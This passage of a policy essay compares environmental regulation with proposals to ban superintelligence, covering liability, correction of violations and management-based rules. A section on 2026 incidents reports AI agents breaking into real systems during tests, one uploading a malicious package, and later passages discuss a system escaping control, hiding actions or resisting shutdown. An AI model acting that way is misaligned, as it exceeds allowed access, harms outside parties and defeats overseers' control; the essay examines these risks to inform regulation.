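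Later experiments gave less extreme results. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a similar game over ten rounds, so players could see what the others did. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 percent with a known threshold and 42 percent with an uncertain one. When the researchers sharply narrowed the range of possible thresholds halfway through, the chance was 61 percent. Each version of the game had only ten groups, so that improvement could be luck. A vaguer warning didn't help.

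*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a later, larger experiment with 750 people. When reaching the threshold took about three-quarters of the players' money, 64 percent of groups reached it if they knew where it was, and 28 percent if they didn't. When it took only about half, uncertainty didn't reduce what people paid in. The researchers think this was probably because the range of possible thresholds was narrower than in earlier experiments. The result therefore doesn't prove that uncertainty is harmless when restraint requires little sacrifice.

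People don't know at what level of capability AI becomes dangerous, and they don't even agree on the odds for each level. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most in this situation, when players knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities.

An AI company faces an incentive much like the students'. If it raises its best model's capability by another point, it keeps the profit, while everyone on Earth shares the additional 1 percent of H. But the students were playing for small sums and couldn't punish anyone who broke a pledge. A law with prison sentences changes the incentives, so the experiments are stronger evidence against voluntary limits, such as the one Pachocki proposed, than against a ban. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement, citing the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade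 with countries that don't take part.

### Some pollution has tipping points too

Some environmental harm rises suddenly. A lake can absorb phosphorus from farms and sewage for years and stay fairly clear, then turn green with algae within a few seasons. Cutting phosphorus back to its earlier level may not clear the water. According to research that Barrett and Dannenberg cite, the polar ice sheets may have a tipping point between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The atmosphere has already passed 350.

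Researchers look for early warnings of abrupt changes, but Barrett and Dannenberg caution that the signals can be wrong or come too late to do much except adapt. Governments still limit phosphorus and carbon dioxide with ordinary emissions rules, so one could argue that a sudden jump in harm doesn't rule out emissions-style standards.

The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a lake or an ice sheet responds to the total pollution from many sources. Before the tipping point, a ton less from one country offsets a ton more from another, so trading still works, and a small violation uses up only a little of the remaining room. For AI, the most capable single system may matter more than any total. A hundred weak models don't obviously add up to one superintelligence, and keeping other models weak doesn't make a powerful one safer.

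### Is the danger from AI gradual or sudden?

The best reason to expect a cliff is that AI may take over AI research. Scher describes a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research and produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A simple sum shows why the loop could make a small difference in capability very important. Suppose a one-point improvement lets AI researchers find another r points, which lead to r² more, and so on:

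total gain = 1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

If r is 0.5, the total gain is 2 points, and if r is 0.9, it is 10. If r reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips. A model that is slightly better at research might therefore lead to a very different outcome. Nobody knows whether r will get that high. Discoveries may become harder as the easy ones run out, and AI researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish.

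Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss is weaker evidence for a cliff, because an ability can appear at an unexpected point and still develop gradually. The remark does support a wide range for T. OpenAI's loss curve has steepened recently, as one would expect if AI had begun to speed up AI research, though larger training runs could also have caused this. Mowshowitz takes the steepening as further evidence that progress is accelerating. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested its models on a small amount of text.

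AI systems have already caused harm on a smaller scale, including the break-ins at other companies that Sanders' office cited, so many AI risks may rise gradually with capability. Scher thinks humanity could probably survive even catastrophes caused by people misusing AI as a tool, such as large cyberattacks. The more serious fear is that a system could become capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. If both views are right, harm rises gradually with capability until some point where it jumps, and regulators could learn a lot from incidents about the gradual rise without learning where the jump occurs.

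The main argument against a sudden catastrophe is that people and organizations change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations adapt than on what the models can do. For example, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly an AI designed it. Two of the three had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

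Kapoor and colleagues also take the feedback loop seriously enough to test for it. They see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer and its progress on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that r was still well below 1 for the agents they tested. The result could go out of date quickly, and they plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

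Kapoor and colleagues' argument about adaptation is stronger for benefits than for harms. A hospital has to adopt an AI system before its patients can benefit, but a company can be hacked by an AI system it never adopted. But taking over the world would require far more than hacking. It would probably take factories, energy and the cooperation of many people, and the time needed to acquire these would give others a chance to respond. Kapoor and colleagues want societies to invest in that response, and they call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

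### What if the gradual view is right?

If harm from AI does rise gradually, much of the emissions model applies. Regulators could collect reports of fraud, hacking and accidents, estimate how much damage different systems do, and tighten the rules as the evidence improved. A small violation would do limited damage, so regulators could tolerate small measurement errors. They could also average harm over time, for example by limiting how many serious incidents a company's systems cause in a year.

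If the damage depends mostly on who uses a system, for what, and how well other people have prepared, two equally capable models could do very different amounts of harm. Regulating the harm itself, or the uses that lead to it, would then probably make more sense than limiting capability. Emissions-style rules would suit AI better in that case, but there would also be less reason to ban superintelligence.

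Legislators can worry about a cliff without being sure there is one. Suppose they think the gradual view is 80 percent likely to be right, and use the invented range for T in the other 20 percent. A limit of 190 would still carry a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, and if H is extinction, that risk could easily outweigh all the smaller harms together. A skeptic would reply that the same arithmetic could justify banning almost any technology that someone has linked to extinction. Whether that objection succeeds depends on how good the evidence for the 20 percent is, and so far it consists mostly of arguments about feedback loops that nobody has seen run to completion.

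## Can a violation be corrected after the fact?

A sudden jump in harm would be less frightening if people could reverse it. Emissions law relies on correcting violations afterwards, because a regulator usually learns that a plant has exceeded its limit only after the gas is in the air.

### What 280 extra tons cost

The coal plant in the earlier example emitted 280 tons of sulfur dioxide more than its allowances covered. Under the U.S. Code, the owner owes a penalty for each excess ton, which Congress set at $2,000 in 1990 and told the EPA to adjust for inflation. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) puts the 2026 rate at $5,200, so the owner owes $1,456,000.

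The owner must also offset the excess by giving up 280 allowances, normally from the following year's supply. According to J. J. Keller's *Part 77 Excess Emissions* (2025), the owner has 60 days after the end of the year to submit an offset plan, and each day of delay is a separate violation. The EPA can ask for a compliance schedule, with interim steps and progress reports, showing how the plant will stay within its allowances in future. Even after the owner pays the penalty, the EPA can seek further penalties under other parts of the Clean Air Act, because each excess ton counts as a separate violation.

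A ton emitted next year does about as much harm as a ton emitted this year, so the offset can bring total harm back to what the law intended. By the earlier estimate, the excess kills about two people and the offset saves about two others. But this works only if allowances are scarce. They sold for two cents each in the EPA's 2024 auction, so there are probably enough spare ones that giving up 280 doesn't reduce anyone's emissions.

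### How Volkswagen made amends

Volkswagen's violation was harder to correct because the company had already sold the polluting cars to hundreds of thousands of people. According to EPA's *Volkswagen Clean Air Act Civil Settlement*, the company had until June 2019 to repair or take off the road at least 85 percent of the affected cars with 2-liter engines. It would owe another $85 million for each percentage point it fell short nationally. Owners could sell their cars back at their September 2015 value or, if regulators approved a repair, have them repaired.

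Volkswagen and its subsidiary Porsche repaid buyers more than $9.5 billion. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, reported that more than 86 percent of those who completed a claim returned the car.

The repairs cut NOx emissions from most of the 2-liter cars by about 80 to 90 percent. A car that had emitted 35 times the limit would still emit between 3.5 and 7 times the limit after the repair. The settlements therefore also required Volkswagen to pay $2.9 billion into trusts that offset the pollution by replacing old diesel trucks, buses and other engines with cleaner ones. The company also had to invest $2 billion in charging stations and the promotion of zero-emission cars, and pay a civil penalty of $1.45 billion.

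These remedies came late but still prevented a lot of harm. *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health* (Barrett, Speth and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the excess emissions between 2008 and 2015 would cause 59 early deaths in the United States, and that bringing every car into compliance by the end of 2016 would prevent about 130 more. *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions* studied Volkswagens in Germany, whose pollution also harmed people in other European countries. It estimated that the excess had already taken 13,000 years of life and that a complete repair by the end of 2017 would save another 29,000. In both cases, about 69 percent of the total harm was still preventable after years of cheating. The American settlement probably prevented a smaller share, since it gave Volkswagen until mid-2019 and didn't require it to fix every car.

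Correction worked in Volkswagen's case because each car did a little damage at a time, so stopping late was still worthwhile. The company also survived and could pay the main settlement, which was $15 billion, or 20 percent of its worth, according to an NPR report carried by Connecticut Public (2016). A federal court in California was still there to approve and enforce the settlements. A superintelligence that escaped human control could do unlimited damage, bankrupt its developer and leave no court to hear the case.

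### When should the law wait for harm?

Governments can make people pay for the harm they cause, or they can regulate dangerous activities before any harm occurs. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1983 working paper, 1984 journal article), identifies four considerations that determine which approach is better.

- Knowledge: if a company understands its risks better than the government does, liability has an advantage, because the company can decide which precautions are worth their cost.
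- Ability to pay: liability deters a company properly only if it has enough money to cover the harm it might cause.
- Chance of a lawsuit: liability also deters too little if the company might never face a suit, for example because nobody can trace the harm to it.
- Administrative cost: courts have to act only when someone suffers harm, whereas regulators have to supervise everyone.

Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while governments should directly regulate activities with serious risks to health or the environment.

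For superintelligence, knowledge somewhat favors liability, because AI companies know more about their models than any official does, although they don't know where the danger point is either. Administrative cost also favors liability, since a new federal department would be expensive. But no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and the victims might not be alive to sue. These two considerations favor regulation so strongly that they should decide the question.

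This doesn't rule out liability for smaller AI accidents. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that combining liability with regulation generally works better than using either alone when the regulator has imperfect information and some companies escape paying for the harm they do.

### How large would the fine have to be?

A company that escapes punishment most of the time needs to pay more when someone catches it. The rule in Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, is:

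damages = harm / chance of being held liable

If a polluter does $1 million of damage and has a one in four chance of being held liable, damages should be $4 million. The polluter then pays $1 million on average, which equals the harm.

For Volkswagen, this rule gives an amount the company could afford. Barrett and colleagues valued the American deaths from the 2008–2015 emissions at about $450 million. The $1.45 billion civil penalty was therefore large enough by itself if Volkswagen had at least a 31 percent chance of being caught. The buybacks and other payments cost the company far more than that penalty.

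For human extinction, the rule gives an amount no company could pay. If a court valued each of eight billion lives at $1 million, a tenth of the figure used earlier for air pollution, the harm would be $8 quadrillion. That is more than 4,500 times what Anthropic was worth at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, which was roughly $1.75 trillion according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The rule then divides the harm by the chance of being held liable, which is zero if everyone is dead.

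Raising a fine above what a company owns doesn't deter it further. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company worth $1.75 trillion is considering a step with a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. The expected harm is $80 trillion, but the company's expected loss is at most 1 percent of its value, or $17.5 billion. If it cared only about money, it would take the step for any gain above that.

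An essay in the magazine Noema by Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages exceed the company's assets and insurance, the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets larger.

The prospect of dying in an extinction should deter executives more than any fine, but they have that motive without a law. That motive does little to restrain people who think the risk is tiny or who expect a competitor to take it anyway.

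One possible remedy is to require insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that an insurer charges a company for expected losses before anything goes wrong. The government has to make insurance compulsory, because a company that couldn't pay for the damage it causes has no reason to insure against it. The paper cites strong evidence of this problem from environmental law, and evidence that insurance requirements can help. Such requirements would help with AI accidents if an insurer could cover the damages. But a fair premium for a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction would be $80 trillion a year, and no insurer could pay the claim.

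Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks when they cause smaller accidents. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of damage, and a court finds that the company's conduct also carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If extinction is valued at $8 quadrillion, that risk is worth $8 billion. In a simplified version of the proposal, the company would owe that amount in punitive damages on top of the $10 million. This would give companies a reason to avoid the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, when a court could still make them pay.

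This is a clever way around the problem, but it has limits. With these numbers, damages for a risk of more than about one in 4,600 would still bankrupt a company worth $1.75 trillion. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. The proposal depends on small accidents coming before large ones, and Weil concedes that it wouldn't work very well if such warnings were rare, or if decision-makers expected them to be.

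Weil wants liability to be the main tool of AI governance. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) was a reply to three researchers who considered liability a stopgap until governments introduced proper regulation. Weil may be right about risks that rise gradually, but the researchers have the better argument about a catastrophe without warning, because there would be no earlier case in which to collect damages.

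### Can extinction trigger a law?

In September 2025, a corporate lawyer posted *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* on the forum LessWrong. It criticizes proposals that define AGI only by its outcome, for example as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argues that nobody could enforce such a ban until the extinction had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

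Other laws apply sooner. The lawyer points out that European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even without a deliberate breach. American export-control law makes it an offense to supply restricted software without a license, whatever the supplier intended.

If a law were violated only when a system caused extinction, no violation could be corrected. But a company would violate a ban on systems that *could* cause extinction as soon as it built one. This violation would be hard to prove, because the company's lawyers would ask how anyone knew what the system could do, and there might be no conclusive evidence until the catastrophe happened.

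The lawyer also expects companies to work as close to the legal line as possible, as multinationals do when they avoid taxes. By the lawyer's rough guess, those multinationals get away with 80 percent of what the law was meant to prevent. A tax system can still function with that much avoidance, but a ban on a technology that might kill everyone can't work if it is "80% avoided". Fines make the problem worse because a rich company can treat them as a business expense. The lawyer fears that legislators would copy the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits companies from selling or using certain systems but, on the lawyer's reading, lets them develop those systems internally.

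The lawyer accepted some of the readers' objections. One was that most AGI bans the readers had heard of limit computing power or chips. For instance, one proposal would forbid anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips. The lawyer agreed that the original claim was "probably too broad" and that a hard limit on chips, though imperfect, was at least workable.

The lawyer's post partly responded to an earlier writer who had asked whether vague definitions were really a problem, since courts use them all the time. The lawyer answered that society can absorb a mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not a mistake about AGI.

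A lawyer in Tokyo offered a counterexample from Japan's tax authority, which deliberately keeps some lines ambiguous and punishes companies that violate the spirit of the law. The authority publishes answers to companies' questions but doesn't consider itself bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. A company that doesn't know exactly where the line is has a reason to stay well away from it, which is useful if crossing it is catastrophic. But this requires a competent and honest authority, and the original post's author worried that companies would move their most dangerous work to countries with laxer rules.

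The best reply is that a ban on an ability applies earlier than a ban on the harm it could do. The lawyer agrees and wants legislators to name specific abilities, such as copying itself without human help. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act already takes much of this approach, because it defines superintelligence by what a system can do. Prosecutors wouldn't have to wait for a system to disempower anyone. If Reason magazine is right that the Act also bans systems with a single precursor ability, such as hacking, they could act earlier still. They could also seek prison sentences, which a company can't treat as a business expense. The lawyer's main objection therefore doesn't defeat the Act, although the clause about disempowering humanity would still be very hard to apply before a system had done so.

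### What people can undo at each stage

A ban on an ability helps only if someone enforces it early enough. A company could violate a ban on superintelligence in stages, and each one would make the violation harder to correct.

| Stage | What people can still do | What they can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stop the training run and delete the model | Engineers' knowledge of how to build it |
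| Internal use | Shut the model down and delete it | Discoveries it has made and secrets it has leaked |
| Release of the weights | Punish the company and order others to delete their copies | Copies that people keep or hide |
| Loss of control | Perhaps nothing | Whatever the system has done |

Sanders and Casar have the first two stages in mind. They want the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Deleting files is quicker than collecting the half a million cars in Volkswagen's recall, but inspectors would have to find every backup, and they couldn't delete what the engineers had learned. The Act's "corporate death penalty" might spread that knowledge, since the staff of a dissolved company would look for work elsewhere, possibly abroad.

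A model used internally to automate AI research may have written code for its successor or produced data to train it. Deleting the first model wouldn't remove its contribution to the second, so inspectors would have to trace everything the first model had worked on.

Some evidence suggests that a company can stop at these stages. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. When it resumed, it ran frontier training without live internet access and had its strongest models continually test the containment. The company also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

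The pause shows that a leading developer can halt its most valuable work for 11 days and then resume it with new safeguards. It is weaker evidence that a government could enforce a ban, because OpenAI chose when to stop and when to restart. The 35 seconds also begin only when someone gives the order, so if staff take a week to notice a problem, the model runs for that week first. A halt works only on computers that OpenAI controls.

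Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them. Volkswagen could satisfy its settlement by removing or fixing 85 percent of the affected cars, because each car removed or fixed reduced pollution. Deleting 85 percent of the copies of a dangerous model would achieve almost nothing, since anyone with a remaining copy could make more. Selling access to a model is much easier to reverse, because the company keeps the weights and can switch off the service.

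After a mild loss of control, people might still be able to shut down the data centers where the rogue system was running. In a more severe case, the superintelligence might have copied itself elsewhere or persuaded people to protect it, and if it had overthrown the government, no agency would remain to have it destroyed.

Evidence of a violation tends to get stronger as the violation gets harder to correct. During training, inspectors have an unfinished model and predictions about its capabilities. After a loss of control, the danger would be obvious even without a benchmark. A regulator who waits for strong evidence may therefore get it too late to correct the violation, which is a reason to require approval before training starts.

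### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents broke into outside computer systems several times in 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

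Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

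These incidents support the emissions approach for current AI systems. People remained in control, the companies could investigate what went wrong, and a government could still demand changes. As with Volkswagen, the remedy came after the damage, but the damage was limited enough to tolerate.

The delays are more worrying. If a power plant pollutes illegally for three months before anyone tells the regulator, it does three months of harm. An AI system that was improving itself might have changed substantially by then. If the feedback loop Scher describes took only months, a delay as long as the one in Australia could use up much of the time available to stop it.

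The record also includes only the break-ins that people discovered. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, which presumably made them easier to reconstruct. A more capable system that hid its actions could do more damage and might never appear in the record, so the corrected incidents are weak evidence about whether people could correct a violation like that.

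## What does environmental law do when emissions cannot be measured or a release would be catastrophic?

When regulators can't measure pollution or couldn't undo an accident, American environmental law mostly relies on rules other than performance standards, including design standards, management-based rules and input limits.

### Pollution without a smokestack

In the early 1970s, the EPA wanted to reduce the asbestos that escapes during building demolition. The dust, which causes cancer, blows off in every direction, so there is nowhere to put a monitor. In 1973 the agency therefore regulated how wreckers worked instead of limiting how much they could emit. They had to wet the crumbly asbestos around boilers, pipes and load-bearing beams and remove it before they knocked the building down.

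Prosecutors charged the Adamo Wrecking Company with breaking this rule at a site in Detroit. The company argued that the Clean Air Act made it a crime to violate an "emission standard", and that a rule about wetting insulation wasn't one. In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that an emission standard had to set a quantitative limit, so the charge failed.

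In August 1977, five months before the decision, Congress gave the EPA explicit power to prescribe work practices. In November 1978, it made violations of work-practice rules punishable in the same way as violations of emission standards.

Those powers are now in sections 111(h) and 112(h) of the Act. The EPA may prescribe a design, a piece of equipment or a way of working if it is "not feasible to prescribe or enforce" a numerical limit. Under the statute, this is the case when the pollutant can't go through a stack or another channel built to emit or capture it, or when measuring emissions from that class of sources is "not practicable due to technological and economic limitations".

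Section 111(h) is an exception to the general ban on requiring a particular technology, and Congress kept it narrow. A company may use a different method if it proves that method works at least as well, and the EPA must return to a numerical limit once one becomes feasible. Courts have also enforced the exception's limits. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2007), a federal appeals court rejected work-practice rules for ceramics kilns because the agency had shown only that it lacked emissions data, not that it couldn't practicably collect any.

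### When one release could kill thousands

A chemical plant can operate cleanly for decades and then kill thousands of people in one night, so a limit on its annual emissions would do little to control the main danger. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how American regulators then looked for new ways to prevent chemical accidents. In 1990, Congress added section 112(r) to the Clean Air Act and ordered a parallel rule to protect workers.

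Section 112(r) starts with a general duty of care that applies to any quantity of an extremely hazardous substance. Anyone who handles such a substance must identify what could go wrong, run a safe facility and limit the damage if an accident happens.

A plant that holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical in one process must meet more detailed requirements. The threshold is 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia and 5,000 pounds for anhydrous sulfur dioxide. A ruptured tank could release 5,000 pounds of sulfur dioxide at ground level within minutes. The coal plant in the earlier example takes an hour and a half to emit that much, and its stack releases the gas diluted and high above the ground.

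A plant above the threshold has to analyze its worst case. If the coal plant keeps 60,000 pounds of ammonia in a tank, the owner must assume that all of it escapes in ten minutes, in weather that keeps the gas near the ground. The owner can't assume that an alarm or automatic valve would stop the leak. The owner then works out how far a dangerous concentration would spread and how many people live within that distance. The analysis doesn't depend on how likely the accident is, which is useful when nobody has enough data to estimate the odds.

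The owner must also review past accidents, prepare for emergencies and send the EPA a risk management plan. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the agency sorts processes into three programs. The lightest applies where a worst-case release would not reach the public and no accident has had off-site consequences in the past five years. The strictest applies mainly to processes in certain industries or covered by the parallel worker-safety rule, and requires measures such as checking the safety of any change before restarting equipment.

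These rules set a threshold that determines which plants have to plan, but they don't ban any chemical or cap how much of it a plant may hold. A plant can store a million pounds of ammonia if it follows the rules, and society accepts that some plants will still have accidents.

The details of the program have changed with each administration. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) recounts that the agency tightened the rules in 2017, withdrew much of that in 2019 and restored many of the requirements in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed loosening the rules again. It estimates that this would save about $235 million to $240 million a year, mostly because some plants would no longer have to adopt safer technology. The general duty would stay as it is. *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a note by the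 law firm Spencer Fane, reported in August that the comment period had closed and a final rule was expected later in the year.

One of the EPA's arguments for the change is that it has no specific data showing that some of the requirements reduce accidents. Such data will always be scarce for catastrophes, because a rule that prevents one disaster every 50 years could look useless for decades. On smaller accidents, SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest for environmental journalists, reports that chemical releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50 percent in recent years. The increase doesn't show whether the 2024 requirements work, since plants had until 2027 to meet most of them.

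### When people can't take the pollution back

Some pollutants stay in the environment long after anyone emits them. Lead from car exhaust settles in soil, where children can still swallow it years later. The EPA limited the lead in gasoline rather than the lead coming out of each tailpipe, so it had to check a few hundred refineries instead of tens of millions of cars.

The makers of lead additives sued, arguing that the EPA hadn't proved that lead from cars had harmed anyone. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the rule by five votes to four. The statute let the EPA act against fuels that "will endanger" public health, and the majority held that this covered a significant risk of harm. Congress later changed the wording to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", which made the EPA's power to act early clearer.

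Gasoline contained about 2 grams of lead per gallon in the early 1970s. The EPA cut the limit for leaded gasoline to 0.1 grams in 1986, and Congress banned lead in fuel for road vehicles starting in 1996. National health surveys found that Americans' average blood lead level fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990. Manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans during those years, so gasoline doesn't account for the whole drop. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

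The Montreal Protocol of 1987 deals with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CFCs leaked from spray cans, refrigerators and foam all over the world, and some last for about a century in the atmosphere. Governments therefore limited how much each country could make and use:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty first required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs. Governments soon strengthened it to a near-total ban, which took effect in 1996 for developed countries and 2010 for the rest. Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls. A UN-backed scientific panel expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about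 2066 over Antarctica.

Some producers cheated. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The treaty could survive several years of illegal production because each additional ton did limited damage and instruments far from the factories could detect the gas.

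The bans on leaded gasoline and CFCs are the closest environmental precedents for a ban on superintelligence, because they stop people from making or selling the dangerous product. But refiners had other ways to raise octane, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. Less capable AI may meet a hospital's needs, but it is not an adequate substitute for a company competing to build the most capable AI.

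### What happens when safety is hard to measure

In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004), the political scientist Peter May studies four areas where regulators tried to move toward rules based on results. He calls accountability for results the "Achilles' heel" of this approach because regulators often can't observe or predict results well enough.

The most expensive failure was in New Zealand, where in 1991 the government replaced prescriptive building rules with general objectives and let builders choose how to meet them. Builders could seek approval from the local council or hire a private certifier, and the law didn't specify any inspections during construction. Builders adopted a cheap stucco-like cladding that let water in. Neither the councils nor the certifiers had the expertise to judge it, and some councils were lenient with builders to attract development.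 Estimates of the number of damaged homes reached 18,000, and several large construction companies went into receivership.

May doesn't conclude that performance standards caused the leaks. Similar cladding also failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. Unlike in those places, the problem in New Zealand grew for years before anyone dealt with it. Two official reviews still supported the performance-based approach, though they criticized how the government had carried it out.

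Fire safety regulators can't wait for a fire to find out whether a building performs well. Engineers use computer models to predict how a fire would spread in a set of scenarios, but deaths depend partly on how people behave, which the models can't predict reliably. Officials also avoid saying how much risk is acceptable. In a survey that May cites, only 20 percent of the officials who helped write building codes were comfortable naming an acceptable number of deaths.

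Nuclear regulators face the same difficulty with meltdowns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses proxies, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns and how often safety systems are out of service. It also relies on inspectors, who spent about 5,000 hours a year on routine inspections at a typical two-reactor site. When congressional investigators surveyed the agency's staff about the new approach, 60 percent of respondents thought it would reduce safety margins.

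The NRC's chairman at the time argued that a poor safety culture at a plant would show up as a series of smaller problems. That is plausible for reactors, which have many parts that can fail separately. It is less reassuring for AI if a system could become dangerously capable without smaller failures first.

May's fourth case, food safety, is mostly management-based. American meat plants used to depend on inspectors who checked carcasses by sight and smell, but bacteria can't be seen or smelled. Since the late 1990s, each plant has had to work out where contamination could enter, set its own limits at those points and keep records. The government also tests some meat for salmonella to check whether these controls work.

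### When should firms write their own rules?

Coglianese and Lazer argue that whether regulators should use this kind of rule depends on how cheaply the government can measure the result and how similar the regulated firms are.

| | Firms are similar and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Result is cheap to measure** | Performance standard or design standard | Performance standard |
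| **Result is expensive or impossible to measure** | Design standard | Management-based rule |

Environmental law can limit a coal plant's emissions directly because stack monitors can measure them. Asbestos released during demolition is hard to measure, so the law requires crews to wet it, a precaution that is sensible on almost any site. Neither approach works well for chemical accidents, because no laboratory test can certify that a plant won't explode, and a refinery and a fertilizer warehouse need different precautions. The law instead requires each plant to plan its own precautions, since the people who run it usually know its weak points better than an inspector does.

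Knowing about a danger doesn't give a firm a reason to look for it or fix it, however. Coglianese and Lazer show that a badly designed rule can even discourage firms from looking. Suppose a company sees a 10 percent chance that a safety study will reveal a way to save $1 million. It also sees a 10 percent chance that the study will reveal a problem that the regulator will make it spend $2 million to fix:

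expected value of the study = 10% × $1 million − 10% × $2 million = −$100,000

The study would be worth $100,000 to the company, before subtracting its cost, if there were no regulator, but with one the company would rather not know the result. An AI company would have much more to lose if finding a forbidden ability meant deleting a model worth billions. The law would therefore have to require companies to do the study as well as act on what it finds, and regulators would have to be able to tell a serious study from a superficial one.

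The early record of the food rules shows how hard that is. In 2000 and 2001, the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42 cases, the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors at every plant, but many could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good.

Even so, the rules may have helped. After they took effect, salmonella in meat fell by 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, though Coglianese and Lazer caution that such comparisons don't rule out other causes. They also report that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997. But the EPA issued its accident rule only in 1996 and gave plants three years to comply, so the rule can't explain much of that drop.

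The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined these choices in a 2018 report, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*. The report sorts rules by whether they require an action or a result, and by whether they address one cause of accidents or the problem as a whole. For example, specifying a pipe's thickness requires an action against one cause, while making the pipeline's owner run a safety program requires action against the whole problem. The report doesn't treat any type as best in general and supports combining them, for example by adding specific requirements to a safety program where regulators already know what works.

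### Leashes for AI

Cary Coglianese has since applied this reasoning to AI with the computer scientist Colton Crum in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), which argues that AI should be regulated like food and chemicals. AI systems differ greatly and change quickly, so a fixed design standard would soon be out of date. Performance standards would often fail too, because harmful outputs can be "too numerous, hard to define, or practically impossible" for a regulator to monitor. The paper makes an exception for narrow uses. For instance, an AI system that operates a car's brakes can be held to the same test as any other braking system.

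The rules would require companies to identify how their systems could fail, test them with simulated attacks, monitor them after release and submit to audits. More dangerous systems would face stricter requirements, and the regulator might have to approve some companies' plans. This is the "leash", which gives the AI room to explore while a person keeps control of it.

Coglianese and Crum's proposal suits the harms they discuss, such as car crashes, biased hiring software and social media posts that encourage self-harm. It is harder to apply to superintelligence, because the main fear is that nobody could control it. They want stricter controls on systems with a bad record, which assumes that people survive the first serious failure and can respond. They also assume that people benefit when AI explores new territory, whereas supporters of a ban think some territory is too dangerous to explore.

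Coglianese and Crum mention complete bans only in passing, comparing them to a roadblock rather than a guardrail. Their argument doesn't rule out a ban, and they accept that specific prohibitions can coexist with management-based rules. A government could ban superintelligence and still apply management-based rules to all AI short of it.

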